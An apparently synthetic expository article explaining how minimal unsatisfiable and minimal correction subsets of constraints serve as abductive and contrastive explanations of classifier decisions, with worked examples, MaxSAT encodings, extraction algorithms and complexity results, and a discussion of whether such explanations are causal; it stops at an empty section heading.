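# Minimal unsatisfiable constraint sets as explanations of model outputs: causal or only correlational?

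## Constraint sets, explanations and causes: the terms needed

Formal explainability is a branch of AI research that uses logical proof to explain the decisions of trained models. A researcher writes the model and one of its decisions as constraints, adds the false claim that the decision was different, and has an automated solver find a small set of facts that rules the claim out. For a model that screens university applicants, the set might consist of two facts, an applicant's work experience and her grades, which together guarantee admission whatever else her application contains. Formal explainability is an alternative to methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature matters but give no such guarantee. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, mentions an explanation without such guarantees that fitted both a declined loan application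 and an approved one.

The cause of an inconsistency among sentences is not obviously the cause of anything in a machine or in the world. But a set of facts that guarantees a decision looks like a cause of it, and the literature often uses causal words. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, write that a minimal contradictory set "explains the causes for this inconsistency". Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, speak of the features "responsible" for a classification. Deciding how far such logical explanations can be treated as causal ones requires terms from both logic and the study of causation.

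### Contradictory constraints

Someone wants to fit a day-long hike, lunch in town and an afternoon concert into one Saturday. Lunch and the concert fit together, but the hike leaves time for neither. Each plan can be written as a variable that is either true or false (H, L and C), and the two clashes as the constraints "not both H and L" and "not both H and C". A set of constraints is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes all of them true, and unsatisfiable, or contradictory, if no assignment does. The two clashes alone are satisfiable, since the person could stay at home. Adding all three wishes as constraints makes the set unsatisfiable.

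The clashes are hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy. The wishes are soft constraints, which a solution may violate, though it incurs a penalty if they have weights.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard constraints but no longer does if any one member is removed. The wishes for the hike and lunch form an MUS, as do the wishes for the hike and the concert. All three wishes together also contradict the hard constraints, but they are not an MUS because the contradiction remains without the concert. A minimal correction subset (MCS) is a set of soft constraints whose removal makes the remaining constraints satisfiable, when removing only part of the set would not. The two MCSes here are the wish for the hike alone and the wishes for lunch and the concert together.

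A minimal set therefore need not be the smallest. The correction that drops lunch and the concert has two members and the one that drops the hike has one, but both are minimal because neither would still be a correction if a member were removed. Finding the correction with the fewest members, or the lowest total weight, is a separate problem called maximum satisfiability, or MaxSAT. The task is to satisfy all the hard constraints and the greatest number, or the greatest total weight, of the soft ones. Iser and Schreiber (2025), in *Practical SAT Solving*, define the cost of a solution as the summed weight of the soft constraints it violates. If the three wishes weigh the same, say 1 each, the best plan drops the hike, at a cost of 1. If the hike weighs 3 and the others 1 each, the best plan keeps the hike and drops the other two, at a cost of 2.

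MaxSAT variables are either true or false. A spending limit on lunch and the concert ticket would require arithmetic, which Max-SMT supports. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", which extends satisfiability with additions such as arithmetic. The definitions of MUS and MCS are the same in both settings. In both, the optimal solution identifies a correction, the constraints to give up, and not an MUS. For example, it can identify the hike as the constraint to drop without showing that the hike clashes with lunch.

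### A classifier with three features

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes three features, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if (x1 and x2) or x3 holds, and 0 otherwise. The full function from inputs to outputs, written κ, fits in a table of eight rows.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | κ(x1, x2, x3) |
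|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take any classifier κ with features 1 to m, a particular input v = (v1, …, vm), and its output c = κ(v). A set S of features is sufficient for the output if

for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. It answers the question "Why this output?". A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another output?", and its definition replaces "every" with "some". A set S of features can change the output if

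for some input x: xi = vi for all i outside S, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a set that can change the output and contains no smaller set that can. Both definitions name only the features, and the values come from v, so at the input (1,0,0) the set {2,3} is short for "x2 = 0 and x3 = 0".

At (1,0,0) the classifier outputs 0. With x2 and x3 fixed at 0, only two rows of the table remain, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0), and both have output 0, so {2,3} is sufficient. It is also minimal, because fixing only x2 allows (1,0,1) and fixing only x3 allows (1,1,0), and both give output 1. Both inputs have x1 = 1, so fixing x1 as well would not exclude either, and {2,3} is the only abductive explanation. (1,1,0) differs from the original input only in feature 2, and (1,0,1) only in feature 3, so {2} and {3} are both contrastive explanations. Feature 1 appears in neither kind of explanation, and changing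 it alone gives (0,0,0), where the output is still 0.

These sets are the MUSes and MCSes of a constraint problem. The hard constraints are the classifier and the false claim that its output was 1. The soft constraints are the three facts x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. These constraints cannot all hold together, and the only minimal set of facts that conflicts with the hard constraints is x2 = 0 and x3 = 0. Giving up either fact removes the contradiction. A MaxSAT solver with equal weights would therefore return {2} or {3}, but not {2,3}, and the weights give no basis for preferring one correction to the other.

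A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations of a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Intuitively, fixing a set of features guarantees the output only if it blocks every way of changing that output. At (1,0,0), the contrastive explanations are {2} and {3}, so a hitting set must contain both features. At (0,0,0), the output is also 0, but it changes if x3 alone changes or if x1 and x2 change together, so the contrastive explanations are {3} and {1,2}. Their minimal hitting sets are {1,3} and {2,3}, and the truth table confirms that these are the abductive explanations.

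### Where the idea came from

The logic predates its use on trained models. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) wanted to locate the faulty parts of a system from a logical description of how it should work and an observation of what it did. One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five gates that adds three binary digits. Given the inputs 1, 0 and 1, a working adder outputs the sum digit 0 and the carry digit 1, but the circuit in the example outputs 1 and 0. This contradicts the assumption that all five gates work.

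Reiter defined a diagnosis as a minimal set of gates for which dropping the assumption that they work removes the contradiction. The adder has three diagnoses: the first exclusive-OR gate alone, the second exclusive-OR gate with the OR gate, and the second exclusive-OR gate with the second AND gate. He also used conflict sets, which are sets of gates that cannot all be working, and proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. In later terminology, each assumption that a gate works is a soft constraint, the diagnoses are MCSes, and the minimal conflict sets are MUSes.

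Reiter's contradiction comes from an observation and is evidence that something in the device has broken. A model under explanation, however, has computed exactly what its parameters determine, and the contradiction exists only because the researcher added a false claim about the output. Reiter also made clear that there may be several possible diagnoses. The three diagnoses of the adder, for example, are all consistent with the constraints he starts from. The usual way to choose among them, he wrote, is to take measurements, for instance by inserting probes into the circuit.

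In 2018 Shih and colleagues brought minimal sufficient sets to machine learning. They worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the features and answer "yes" when it reaches a threshold. They compiled these classifiers into decision diagrams and defined a prime-implicant explanation as a minimal set of features that, once fixed, makes all the others irrelevant to the decision. Their running example admits students based on four yes-or-no features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grade average. The probabilities they list for all 16 possible applicants show that an applicant with a "yes" on all four has three minimal sufficient sets for her admission: work experience and grades; first application, exam and grades; and work experience, first application and exam. One decision can thus have several abductive explanations of different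 sizes, so reporting only one of them involves a choice.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, reached the same notion through abduction, the search for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Their method does not require compiling the model. It works for any model that can be written as constraints for a solver that can check whether some constraints entail others, and they tried it on neural networks. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, describes the two proposals as independent and their definitions as equivalent. The 2020 proof of the duality identified abductive explanations with MUSes and contrastive ones with MCSes, and then needed little beyond Reiter's theorem.

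### Correlation, intervention and but-for dependence

Two variables X and Y are correlated, in the broad sense, if learning the value of one changes the probabilities for the other, that is, if P(Y = y | X = x) differs from P(Y = y) for some values x and y. Correlation is a property of a population or a data set. It has no direction, and it can arise because X influences Y, Y influences X, or something else influences both, or because of the data collection method.

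An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. The probability that Y equals y after someone sets X to x is usually written P(Y = y | do(X = x)). It may differ from the probability that Y equals y among the cases where X happened to equal x.

The three-feature classifier shows how correlation and causation can differ. If a data set contains only the inputs (0,0,0) and (1,0,1), in equal numbers, with outputs 0 and 1 respectively, the output always equals both x1 and x3, so it correlates perfectly with each. Intervening on x1 leaves the output unchanged. Setting it to 0 in (1,0,1) gives (0,0,1), with output 1, and setting it to 1 in (0,0,0) gives (1,0,0), with output 0. The same operation on x3 reverses the output in both cases. Analysis of the recorded inputs and outputs alone could not have found this difference, because x1 and x3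 are equal in every recorded input.

An outcome has but-for dependence on a fact if changing that fact, with everything else the same, would have changed the outcome. The name comes from the legal test of whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. At (1,0,0), the output 0 has but-for dependence on x2 = 0 and on x3 = 0, but not on x1 = 1. When the rest of a classifier's input is held fixed, a feature passes this test if and only if it forms a contrastive explanation by itself.

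Membership of an abductive explanation is a weaker condition than but-for dependence. If the student with four favourable features loses only her work experience, her probability of admission falls to 0.61, and if she loses only her grades, it falls to 0.56. Both are above the threshold of 0.50, and the other two single changes lower it less. Her admission therefore has no but-for dependence on any one feature, although work experience and grades together guarantee it. Such cases with backups are a main reason why theorists of causation, including Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, looked for definitions of a cause that go beyond the but-for test.

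### Three causal questions

Someone who asks what caused a model's decision may want to know which inputs cause the output. For this question, the model is a fixed function and the relevant interventions are edits to the input. A researcher can intervene by changing a feature and running the model again. Editing one feature leaves the others unchanged, even if the quantities they represent change together in the real world.

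The truth table does not determine which internal mechanism produces the output, because many mechanisms share one table. One device could compute the three-feature function as (x1 and x2) or x3, with an internal part that checks whether x1 and x2 are both 1. Another could compute it as (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3), which gives the same output on all eight inputs without such a part. A third could look up the output in a stored list. All three have the same abductive and contrastive explanations over their features at every input. Distinguishing them requires interventions on internal parts, and any constraints meant to describe the mechanism must mention those parts.

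The remaining question is what causes what in the world the data came from. Shih and colleagues' first example is a classifier that detects pregnancy from three test results and answers "yes" when the probability passes a threshold, say 90%. A positive urine test may well belong to a minimal set that guarantees the "yes", and editing the recorded result may reverse the model's answer, but it will not change whether the patient is pregnant. Pregnancy causes the test result, which the classifier then uses to compute its answer. The arrows in this classifier's network happen to run from pregnancy to the tests, as the biology does, but a network's arrows don't always match the direction of causation. The admissions classifier has the same form, and its network has an arrow from being admitted to having had a job beforehand.

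## Writing the model as constraints and choosing which are soft

In the examples so far, the model was hard and the feature values were soft. An analyst can divide the constraints differently, and the division determines whether the minimal set is about the inputs, the model's computations or its intermediate values.

### The full set for the three-feature classifier

At (1,1,1) the three-feature classifier outputs 1, because (x1 and x2) or x3 is true. The constraints below follow the general recipe for Boolean models in Marques-Silva's 2026 overview. Each feature has a switch that fixes it at its actual value, and "↔" means that both sides are true or both are false.

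| Constraint | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| a ↔ (x1 and x2) | model | hard |
| y ↔ (a or x3) | model | hard |
| h1 ↔ (x1 = 1) | switch for feature 1 | hard |
| h2 ↔ (x2 = 1) | switch for feature 2 | hard |
| h3 ↔ (x3 = 1) | switch for feature 3 | hard |
| y = 0 | negated prediction | hard |
| h1 | feature 1 keeps its value | soft |
| h2 | feature 2 keeps its value | soft |
| h3 | feature 3 keeps its value | soft |

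The variable a stores an intermediate result and y stores the output. For every input, the model's formulas must leave exactly one possible value for y, or the solver could find outputs that the classifier never gives. Many solvers accept only clauses, which are statements joined by "or", so the first line of the table becomes three clauses: (not a, or x1), (not a, or x2), and (a, or not x1, or not x2).

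The definition of each switch is a hard constraint, and the requirement that the switch be on is a soft one. Dropping h2 leaves x2 free to be 0 or 1, rather than setting it to 0.

If y is 0, then a and x3 must both be 0, and a can be 0 only if x1 or x2 is 0. The fact x3 = 1 therefore contradicts the hard constraints by itself, and so do x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 together. The MUSes are {h3} and {h1, h2}, which correspond to the abductive explanations {3} and {1,2}. Restoring consistency requires dropping h3 and either h1 or h2, so the contrastive explanations are {1,3} and {2,3}.

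Features with more than two values need extra variables and constraints. In an example from Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, one feature can be 0, 1 or 2. The encoding gives it three Boolean variables, one per value, but still only a single switch. A hard constraint requires exactly one of the three variables to be true.

### Decision trees

*Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) uses a boosted-tree model that sorts iris flowers into three species (setosa, versicolor and virginica) from four measurements. The model has six small decision trees, two for each species. In each tree, a series of yes-or-no tests leads to a leaf with a number, which is added to the total for that tree's species. The model predicts the species with the highest total.

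One of the setosa trees has a single test, and each of its two paths becomes an implication:

if petal length < 2.45, then r = 0.42762

if petal length ≥ 2.45, then r = −0.21853

Here r is the tree's contribution to the setosa score. Deeper trees have longer conditions. One path in a virginica tree, for example, requires a petal length of at least 4.75 and a petal width below 1.7. If a tree outputs a class instead of a number, the class replaces r.

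The six trees compare petal length with only four thresholds: 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85. A Boolean encoding can therefore use one variable per threshold, with hard constraints stating that a length below one threshold is also below every higher one. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* that the prediction cannot change while every feature stays between the same neighbouring thresholds. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4, the soft constraint "petal length = 1.4" is therefore equivalent to "petal length < 2.45", and whatever it guarantees holds for every petal length below 2.45.

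The tests are Boolean, but adding up the leaf numbers is arithmetic, so an SMT encoding uses a real-valued variable for each tree and an equation for each species' score. Majority voting in a random forest only requires counting trees, and Izza and colleagues give a purely Boolean encoding for such forests.

### A ReLU neuron

A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In an example from Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, a neuron with two 0/1 inputs computes the sum x1 + x2 − 0.5, and the classifier outputs 1 if the neuron's output is above 0. The encoding splits the sum into a positive part t, which is the neuron's output, and a negative part s:

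x1 + x2 − 0.5 = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then t ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

The binary variable z prevents t and s from both being positive. At (1,0) the sum is 0.5, so t = 0.5 and s = 0. At (0,0) the sum is −0.5, so t = 0 and s = 0.5. Without z, t = 0.5 and s = 1 would also satisfy the constraints at (0,0), because their difference is −0.5, and the encoding would wrongly allow an output of 1 there.

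To explain the output 1 at (1,0), the analyst adds the hard constraint t ≤ 0 and the soft constraints x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. If x1 is 1, the sum is 0.5 or 1.5, so t is positive and x1 = 1 alone contradicts the hard constraints. If only x2 = 0 is enforced, x1 can be 0, which makes t equal to 0 and satisfies the hard constraints, so the only abductive explanation is {1}.

With 0/1 inputs, this classifier just computes "x1 or x2", so a Boolean formula could replace the arithmetic. But in a larger network, the neuron's output of 0, 0.5 or 1.5 would go to the next layer, which multiplies it by a weight and adds it to other outputs. Inputs such as age or income can also take a huge number of values. Listing all the combinations as Boolean cases becomes impractical, whereas linear equations describe them compactly. This is why encodings of networks normally use SMT with linear arithmetic or mixed-integer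 programming, which uses linear inequalities and requires some variables, such as z, to be whole numbers. Ignatiev and colleagues tried both kinds of solver in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They left out the final softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, because it does not change which score is highest.

### What each choice of soft constraints asks

Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a network small enough to show the alternatives. Its three features range from 0 to 4, and it has two hidden neurons:

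n1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3)

n2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3)

The output scores are n1 − 4n2 for class 1 and −n1 + 4n2 for class 2, so the network predicts class 2 only if 4n2 is greater than n1. At the input (1,1,3), n1 is 5 and n2 is 0, so the network predicts class 1.

Making the feature values soft lets us find which inputs suffice for the output. Kolárik and colleagues give {1,3} as an abductive explanation because, with x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the sum inside n2 cannot rise above 0 even if x2 is 4. By the same arithmetic, {1,2} and {2,3} are also abductive explanations, and no single feature is enough.

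We can make the internal activations soft to find which intermediate conditions are sufficient for the prediction. The network's equations and the negated prediction stay hard, the soft constraints are n1 = 5 and n2 = 0, and the features can take any value in their range. n2 = 0 is sufficient because class 2 would then need a negative n1, which a ReLU neuron cannot output. n1 = 5 is not sufficient, because at the input (2.5, 4, 0) n1 is also 5 but n2 is 1.5, and the network predicts class 2 since 4 × 1.5 is more than 5. The only MUS is therefore {n2 = 0}. The features have to be free here because fixing them would make the hard constraints contradict each other, and the minimal set would be empty.

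A third option makes the model's equations soft and the feature values hard. A minimal unsatisfiable set then contains the computations needed to guarantee the output at this input, as in Reiter's diagnosis of the adder. For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), the soft constraints are a ↔ (x1 and x2) and y ↔ (a or x3). The second equation alone contradicts y = 0 because x3 is 1, so the "and" computation is not needed. At (1,1,0), both equations are needed.

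The answer depends on how the analyst writes the model. The same classifier can be written as (x1 or x3) and (x2 or x3), with one equation for each "or" and one for the "and". At (1,1,1) the MUS then contains all three equations, since dropping any of them allows y to be 0. An analyst who only wants to know which inputs suffice can use either formula, but one who makes a claim about computations needs equations that match the steps the device performs.

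The minimal set also depends on whether the rule that ReLU outputs cannot be negative stays when a neuron's equation is removed. Suppose the equations for n1 and n2 are soft and the input (1,1,3) is hard. If the rule stays as a separate hard constraint, the equation for n2 is enough to guarantee class 1. If the rule is removed with the equation, n1 could be −1, which would allow class 2, so the minimal set needs both equations.

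### Two uses of MaxSAT

In the problems above, the soft constraints are the candidates for the explanation. When h1, h2 and h3 are the soft constraints for the three-feature classifier, a MaxSAT solver returns a correction such as {1,3}, whose members are features an analyst can report.

Ignatiev and colleagues used MaxSAT differently for boosted trees in 2022. They used the leaf weights as the weights of the soft constraints, and they used the solver only to check whether another class could win. For a candidate set of features, the method fixes their values as hard constraints and finds the largest possible value of another class's score minus the predicted class's score. If the result is negative for every other class, the candidate set guarantees the prediction. A model with K classes therefore needs up to K − 1 such checks for each candidate set.

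Their example flower has a sepal length of 5.1, a sepal width of 3.5, a petal length of 1.4 and a petal width of 0.2, and the model classifies it as setosa. The table below lists the soft constraints for checking virginica against setosa. Each of these species has two trees with the same paths, so the weights combine both.

| Soft constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| not on the setosa path "petal length < 2.45" | 0.72284 |
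| on the setosa path "petal length ≥ 2.45" | 0.41527 |
| not on the virginica path "petal length < 4.75" | 0.41645 |
| on the virginica path "petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width < 1.7" | 0.16249 |
| on the virginica path "petal length ≥ 4.75, petal width ≥ 1.7" | 0.72452 |

A path that lowers the virginica score or raises the setosa score counts against virginica, so the encoding rewards not taking it and subtracts a constant afterwards. With a petal length of 1.4 as the only hard feature value, none of the five soft constraints can hold. The virginica score is −0.41645 and the setosa score is 0.72284, a difference of −1.13929. Versicolor comes closer, with a maximum score of 0.64125, but the difference is still −0.08159. Petal length is therefore sufficient by itself for the setosa prediction. Fixing the other three features instead is not enough, because a petal length of 5 would then give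 virginica 0.16249 and setosa −0.41527.

The explanation {petal length} comes from repeating these checks on different sets of features. It differs from the set of soft constraints that the solver violated, which contains only tree paths. Izza and colleagues separate the two by writing the feature values as "relaxable" clauses and the leaf weights as a separate objective. They use MaxSAT because sums of real numbers are hard to encode efficiently in Boolean logic. However, Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* that SAT and MaxSAT methods often still fail to scale as trees become deeper and more numerous.

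The example also shows that the explanation depends on which claim the analyst negates. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), a paper on explaining a model's confidence, notes that the usual guarantee is about the predicted class. The original flower's setosa score is 1.12639 above the next highest score, but fixing only petal length guarantees a lead of 0.08159. To explain the large lead, an analyst would have to replace "another species wins" with a claim such as "setosa leads by less than 1", and might get a larger set.

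### Weights and grouping

Analysts can also use weights to specify which explanations they prefer. The abduction paper by Ignatiev and colleagues gives each hypothesis a cost in its general definition of an explanation problem, but its method sets all costs to 1. *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and colleagues, 2023) looks for explanations with the lowest total cost under a chosen cost function.

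At (1,1,1), the three-feature classifier has the abductive explanations {3} and {1,2}. If every feature has weight 1, {3} has the lowest total weight. If x3 is the result of an expensive medical test and has weight 5, {1,2} has the lowest total weight, which is 2. The weights determine which explanation the solver returns, but they don't change the minimal sets. The same is true of corrections, as in the Saturday plans example.

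Grouping features changes the minimal sets. Suppose x2 and x3 share one switch, so the solver must keep or drop them together, while x1 has its own. Keeping the pair guarantees the output because x3 alone does, but keeping only x1 doesn't. The only abductive explanation is now the group {x2, x3}, which includes x2 although it is unnecessary when x3 is kept. Feature x1 no longer appears in any explanation, although it belonged to {x1, x2} when each feature had its own switch.

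The same happens when an analyst groups pixels into regions of an image. A region can belong to a minimal set because of a few of its pixels, and the set does not show which ones. Grouping also affects which set has the lowest total weight. Suppose one region of 12 pixels guarantees a classification, and so do two regions of 3 pixels together. A search for the lowest total weight selects the large region if each region has weight 1, but the two small ones if each pixel has weight 1. Similarly, if both hidden neurons in the example above share a single switch, the answer is "the hidden layer", whereas separate switches identify n2.

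An analyst can also split a feature's equality constraint into two bounds and make each one soft separately. For example, x1 = 1 becomes x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 1. In the network at (1,1,3), the lower bounds x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 are enough to guarantee class 1, so the upper bounds are unnecessary. Kolárik and colleagues give this result as an interval explanation, with x1 between 1 and 4 and x3 between 3 and 4. It is more informative than the two exact values because it shows that raising either feature would not change the class.

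Ignatiev and colleagues describe the weight of a soft constraint as a preference for satisfying it, so the weight on a feature's switch is not evidence of how strongly the feature influences the output. Multiplying the weight of h3 by 100 leaves the classifier's output the same on all eight inputs, so no experiment on the classifier could show which weight was right. At (1,0,0), feature 1 belongs to no minimal set, whatever its weight. The leaf weights of a boosted-tree model, by contrast, are part of the model, and changing them can change its predictions. But they don't measure a feature's influence either, because a leaf's weight applies to a whole path of tests, often on several features, and its effect on the decision depends on what the other trees add.

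## Extracting a minimal set

Most solvers that report a contradiction can also return an unsatisfiable core, a set of soft constraints proved to contradict the hard ones. The core depends on which proof the solver found, so it may contain constraints that are unnecessary for the contradiction. For the three-feature classifier at (1,1,1), where the output is 1, a solver could return x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 as a core, although x3 = 1 alone contradicts the negated prediction.

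The features in a core are sufficient for the output, but the set may not be subset-minimal, unlike the abductive explanations {3} and {1,2}. Reducing a core to a subset-minimal set takes at most one further check per feature, but finding a smallest set, here {3}, can take exponentially many checks.

### Removing features one at a time

Deletion is the simplest extraction method. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which guarantees the output, and then tries to free the features one by one. For each feature, a solver looks for an input that matches all the other fixed features but has a different output. If no such input exists, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again. The table shows two runs at (1,1,1) that differ only in the order of the features.

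| Order | Feature tested | Other fixed features | Input with output 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2, 3 | none | free 1 |
| | 2 | 3 | none | free 2 |
| | 3 | none | (0,0,0) | keep 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | none | free 3 |
| | 1 | 2 | (0,1,0) | keep 1 |
| | 2 | 1 | (1,0,0) | keep 2 |

The first run returns {3} and the second returns {1,2}.

One pass over the features is enough because sufficiency is monotone: a sufficient set remains sufficient when you add features to it. Every input that matches the original on features 1, 2 and 3 also matches it on features 1 and 2, so fixing an extra feature can't introduce an input that gives a different output. The second run keeps feature 1 because {2} is not sufficient. Later steps only free more features, so no later set without feature 1 could be sufficient either, and the algorithm never has to test feature 1 again.

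This argument uses no property of the classifier, so it also holds for a neural network whose output rises and falls irregularly as a feature increases. Deletion requires only that the guarantee be monotone, which it always is. The classifier itself can be non-monotone, meaning that its output sometimes falls when a feature rises.

The argument fails for some weaker guarantees. Suppose an analyst only requires the output to stay the same for at least 70% of the combinations of values of the free features, all equally likely. At (1,0,0), where the output is 0, fixing x3 alone preserves the output in 75% of cases, so {3} passes. Fixing x1 as well leaves only (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), which have different outputs, so {1,3} fails at 50%. Deletion in the order 2, 1, 3 tests {1,3} first, so it keeps feature 2. It then frees feature 1, keeps feature 3 and returns {2,3}, although {3} alone passes. Marques-Silva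 lists this lack of monotonicity among the difficulties of probabilistic explanations in his 2026 overview.

With the full guarantee, each abductive explanation can be obtained by testing the features in some order. To obtain {1,2}, the analyst tests the features outside it first. The first feature tested stays only if changing it alone could change the output, which is equivalent to its belonging to every abductive explanation. A lender who would rather not mention an applicant's age can therefore test age first, and the reported explanation will omit it unless the decision has but-for dependence on age. The reported set still guarantees the output, so readers can't tell from it how the lender chose the order.

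Deletion makes one check per feature, which is slow for an image with hundreds of pixels. Starting from an unsatisfiable core saves checks, because the algorithm can free everything outside the core immediately. It can also test features in batches. VERIX+, a method for neural networks, splits the remaining features in half, tries to free a whole half at once, and splits again only when that fails.

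Features that are freed as a batch must be tested together. At (1,1,1), changing any one feature leaves the output at 1, so each of the three passes an individual test, but freeing all of them allows the output 0. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that features can safely be added to the set in batches using only individual tests. If freeing a feature by itself allows a different output, every sufficient set contains that feature, so separate tests on different processors can identify any number of such features at the same time.

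### What a MaxSAT optimum gives

A single MaxSAT call on the original constraints returns a correction rather than an abductive explanation. At (1,1,1), with weight 1 on each switch, the solver drops either {1,3} or {2,3}, with a total weight of 2. Each is a smallest contrastive explanation, and the solution also includes a changed input, such as (0,1,0) for {1,3}.

### Finding the smallest abductive explanation

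MaxSAT can still help to find the smallest abductive explanation, which by the hitting-set duality is a smallest hitting set of all the contrastive explanations. Listing all of them first could take far too long. The implicit hitting-set method discovers them only as needed, in a loop:

1. Find a smallest set of features that hits every contrastive explanation found so far.
2. Check whether that set is sufficient for the output. If it is, stop.
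3. Otherwise, take the input that the check found, reduce its differences from the original input to a contrastive explanation, and return to step 1.

At (1,1,1), the loop starts with no contrastive explanations, so the smallest hitting set is the empty set. The empty set is not sufficient, because (0,0,0) gives output 0. Restoring x2 = 1 gives (0,1,0), which still has output 0. Also restoring either x1 or x3 would return the output to 1, so {1,3} is a contrastive explanation.

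The smallest hitting sets are now {1} and {3}. If the solver picks {1}, the check finds (1,0,0), which yields the contrastive explanation {2,3}. Only feature 3 hits both {1,3} and {2,3}. Fixing x3 = 1 guarantees the output, so the loop stops with {3}.

The loop can stop at that point because any abductive explanation must hit the contrastive explanations already found, so none can be smaller than the smallest set that hits them. *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2016) uses the same reasoning with weights. With the earlier weights of 5 for feature 3 and 1 for the others, the loop returns {1,2} instead.

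MaxSAT solves step 1. Each known contrastive explanation becomes a hard constraint requiring at least one of its features, and each soft constraint leaves out one feature. The optimal solution is then the candidate explanation, whereas with the original constraints it was a correction. Some MaxSAT solvers, such as MaxHS, run this loop with the two roles swapped. They collect contradictory sets and look for the set of constraints with the lowest total weight that includes at least one member of each.

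### Listing every minimal set

Since one decision may have many explanations, an analyst may want all of them. Marques-Silva reports that researchers in formal explainability extensively use algorithms in the style of MARCO, a method for listing MUSes and MCSes. These algorithms keep track of the feature sets they have not yet ruled out and repeatedly pick one.

If the set is sufficient, the algorithm shrinks it by deletion to an abductive explanation, then removes from the record every set that contains this explanation. If the set is not sufficient, the algorithm adds features until it cannot add another without making the set sufficient. The features left out form a contrastive explanation, and the algorithm removes from the record every set that contains none of them.

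For (1,1,1), the record starts with all eight subsets of the three features.

| Set taken | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Sets left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | yes | abductive {3} | ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,2} |
| {1,2} | yes | abductive {1,2} | ∅, {1}, {2} |
| {1} | no | contrastive {2,3} | {2} |
| {2} | no | contrastive {1,3} | none |

Four sets are enough to settle all eight. Because 50 features have more than a quadrillion subsets, a real implementation stores the record as a Boolean formula with one variable per feature instead of listing them all. A SAT solver then finds the next set or proves that none is left. An analyst can stop early, and every explanation found so far will be valid, but others may be missing.

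### How hard each task is

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof takes very long. coNP is the class where every "no" has such a proof. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is in coNP, because one input with the same values for those features but a different output proves that the set is not sufficient.

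Deciding whether there is a contrastive explanation with at most k features is in NP, because an input that differs from the original in at most k features and has another output proves that such an explanation exists. The same question for abductive explanations is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, because verifying a proposed set of features requires checking all the inputs that agree with the original on those features.

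| Task, for m features | Method | Difficulty for a general classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether one set is sufficient | one solver query | in coNP |
| Find one abductive explanation | deletion | at most m checks |
| Find a smallest contrastive explanation | one MaxSAT call | yes-or-no version in NP |
| Find a smallest abductive explanation | hitting-set loop | yes-or-no version in Σ₂ᵖ, with exponentially many rounds in the worst case |
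| Find all explanations | MARCO-style enumeration | possibly exponentially many explanations |

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) draws the same distinction between subset-minimal explanations, which need a linear number of checks, and smallest ones, which need hitting-set optimisation. The number of explanations can also be a problem. If a classifier takes a majority vote over 21 yes-or-no features and every feature of an input is "yes", any 11 features guarantee the result and no 10 do, so the decision has 352,716 abductive explanations.

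The checks are easy for some models, such as decision trees. A tree's output can change only if the input reaches a leaf with another class, so an explanation has to block every path to such a leaf. In an example from Marques-Silva's 2022 survey, three paths lead to the other class. Fixing feature 3 blocks the first, fixing feature 5 blocks the second, and fixing either feature 2 or feature 5 blocks the third. The explanation is therefore {3,5}, a minimal hitting set of {3}, {5} and {2,5}. Finding such an explanation takes linear time in the size of the tree.

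A smallest explanation can be hard to find even when each check is easy, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) proves a result of this kind by converting a hitting-set problem into a model whose explanations with at most k features correspond to hitting sets of at most k elements.

### Tree ensembles in practice

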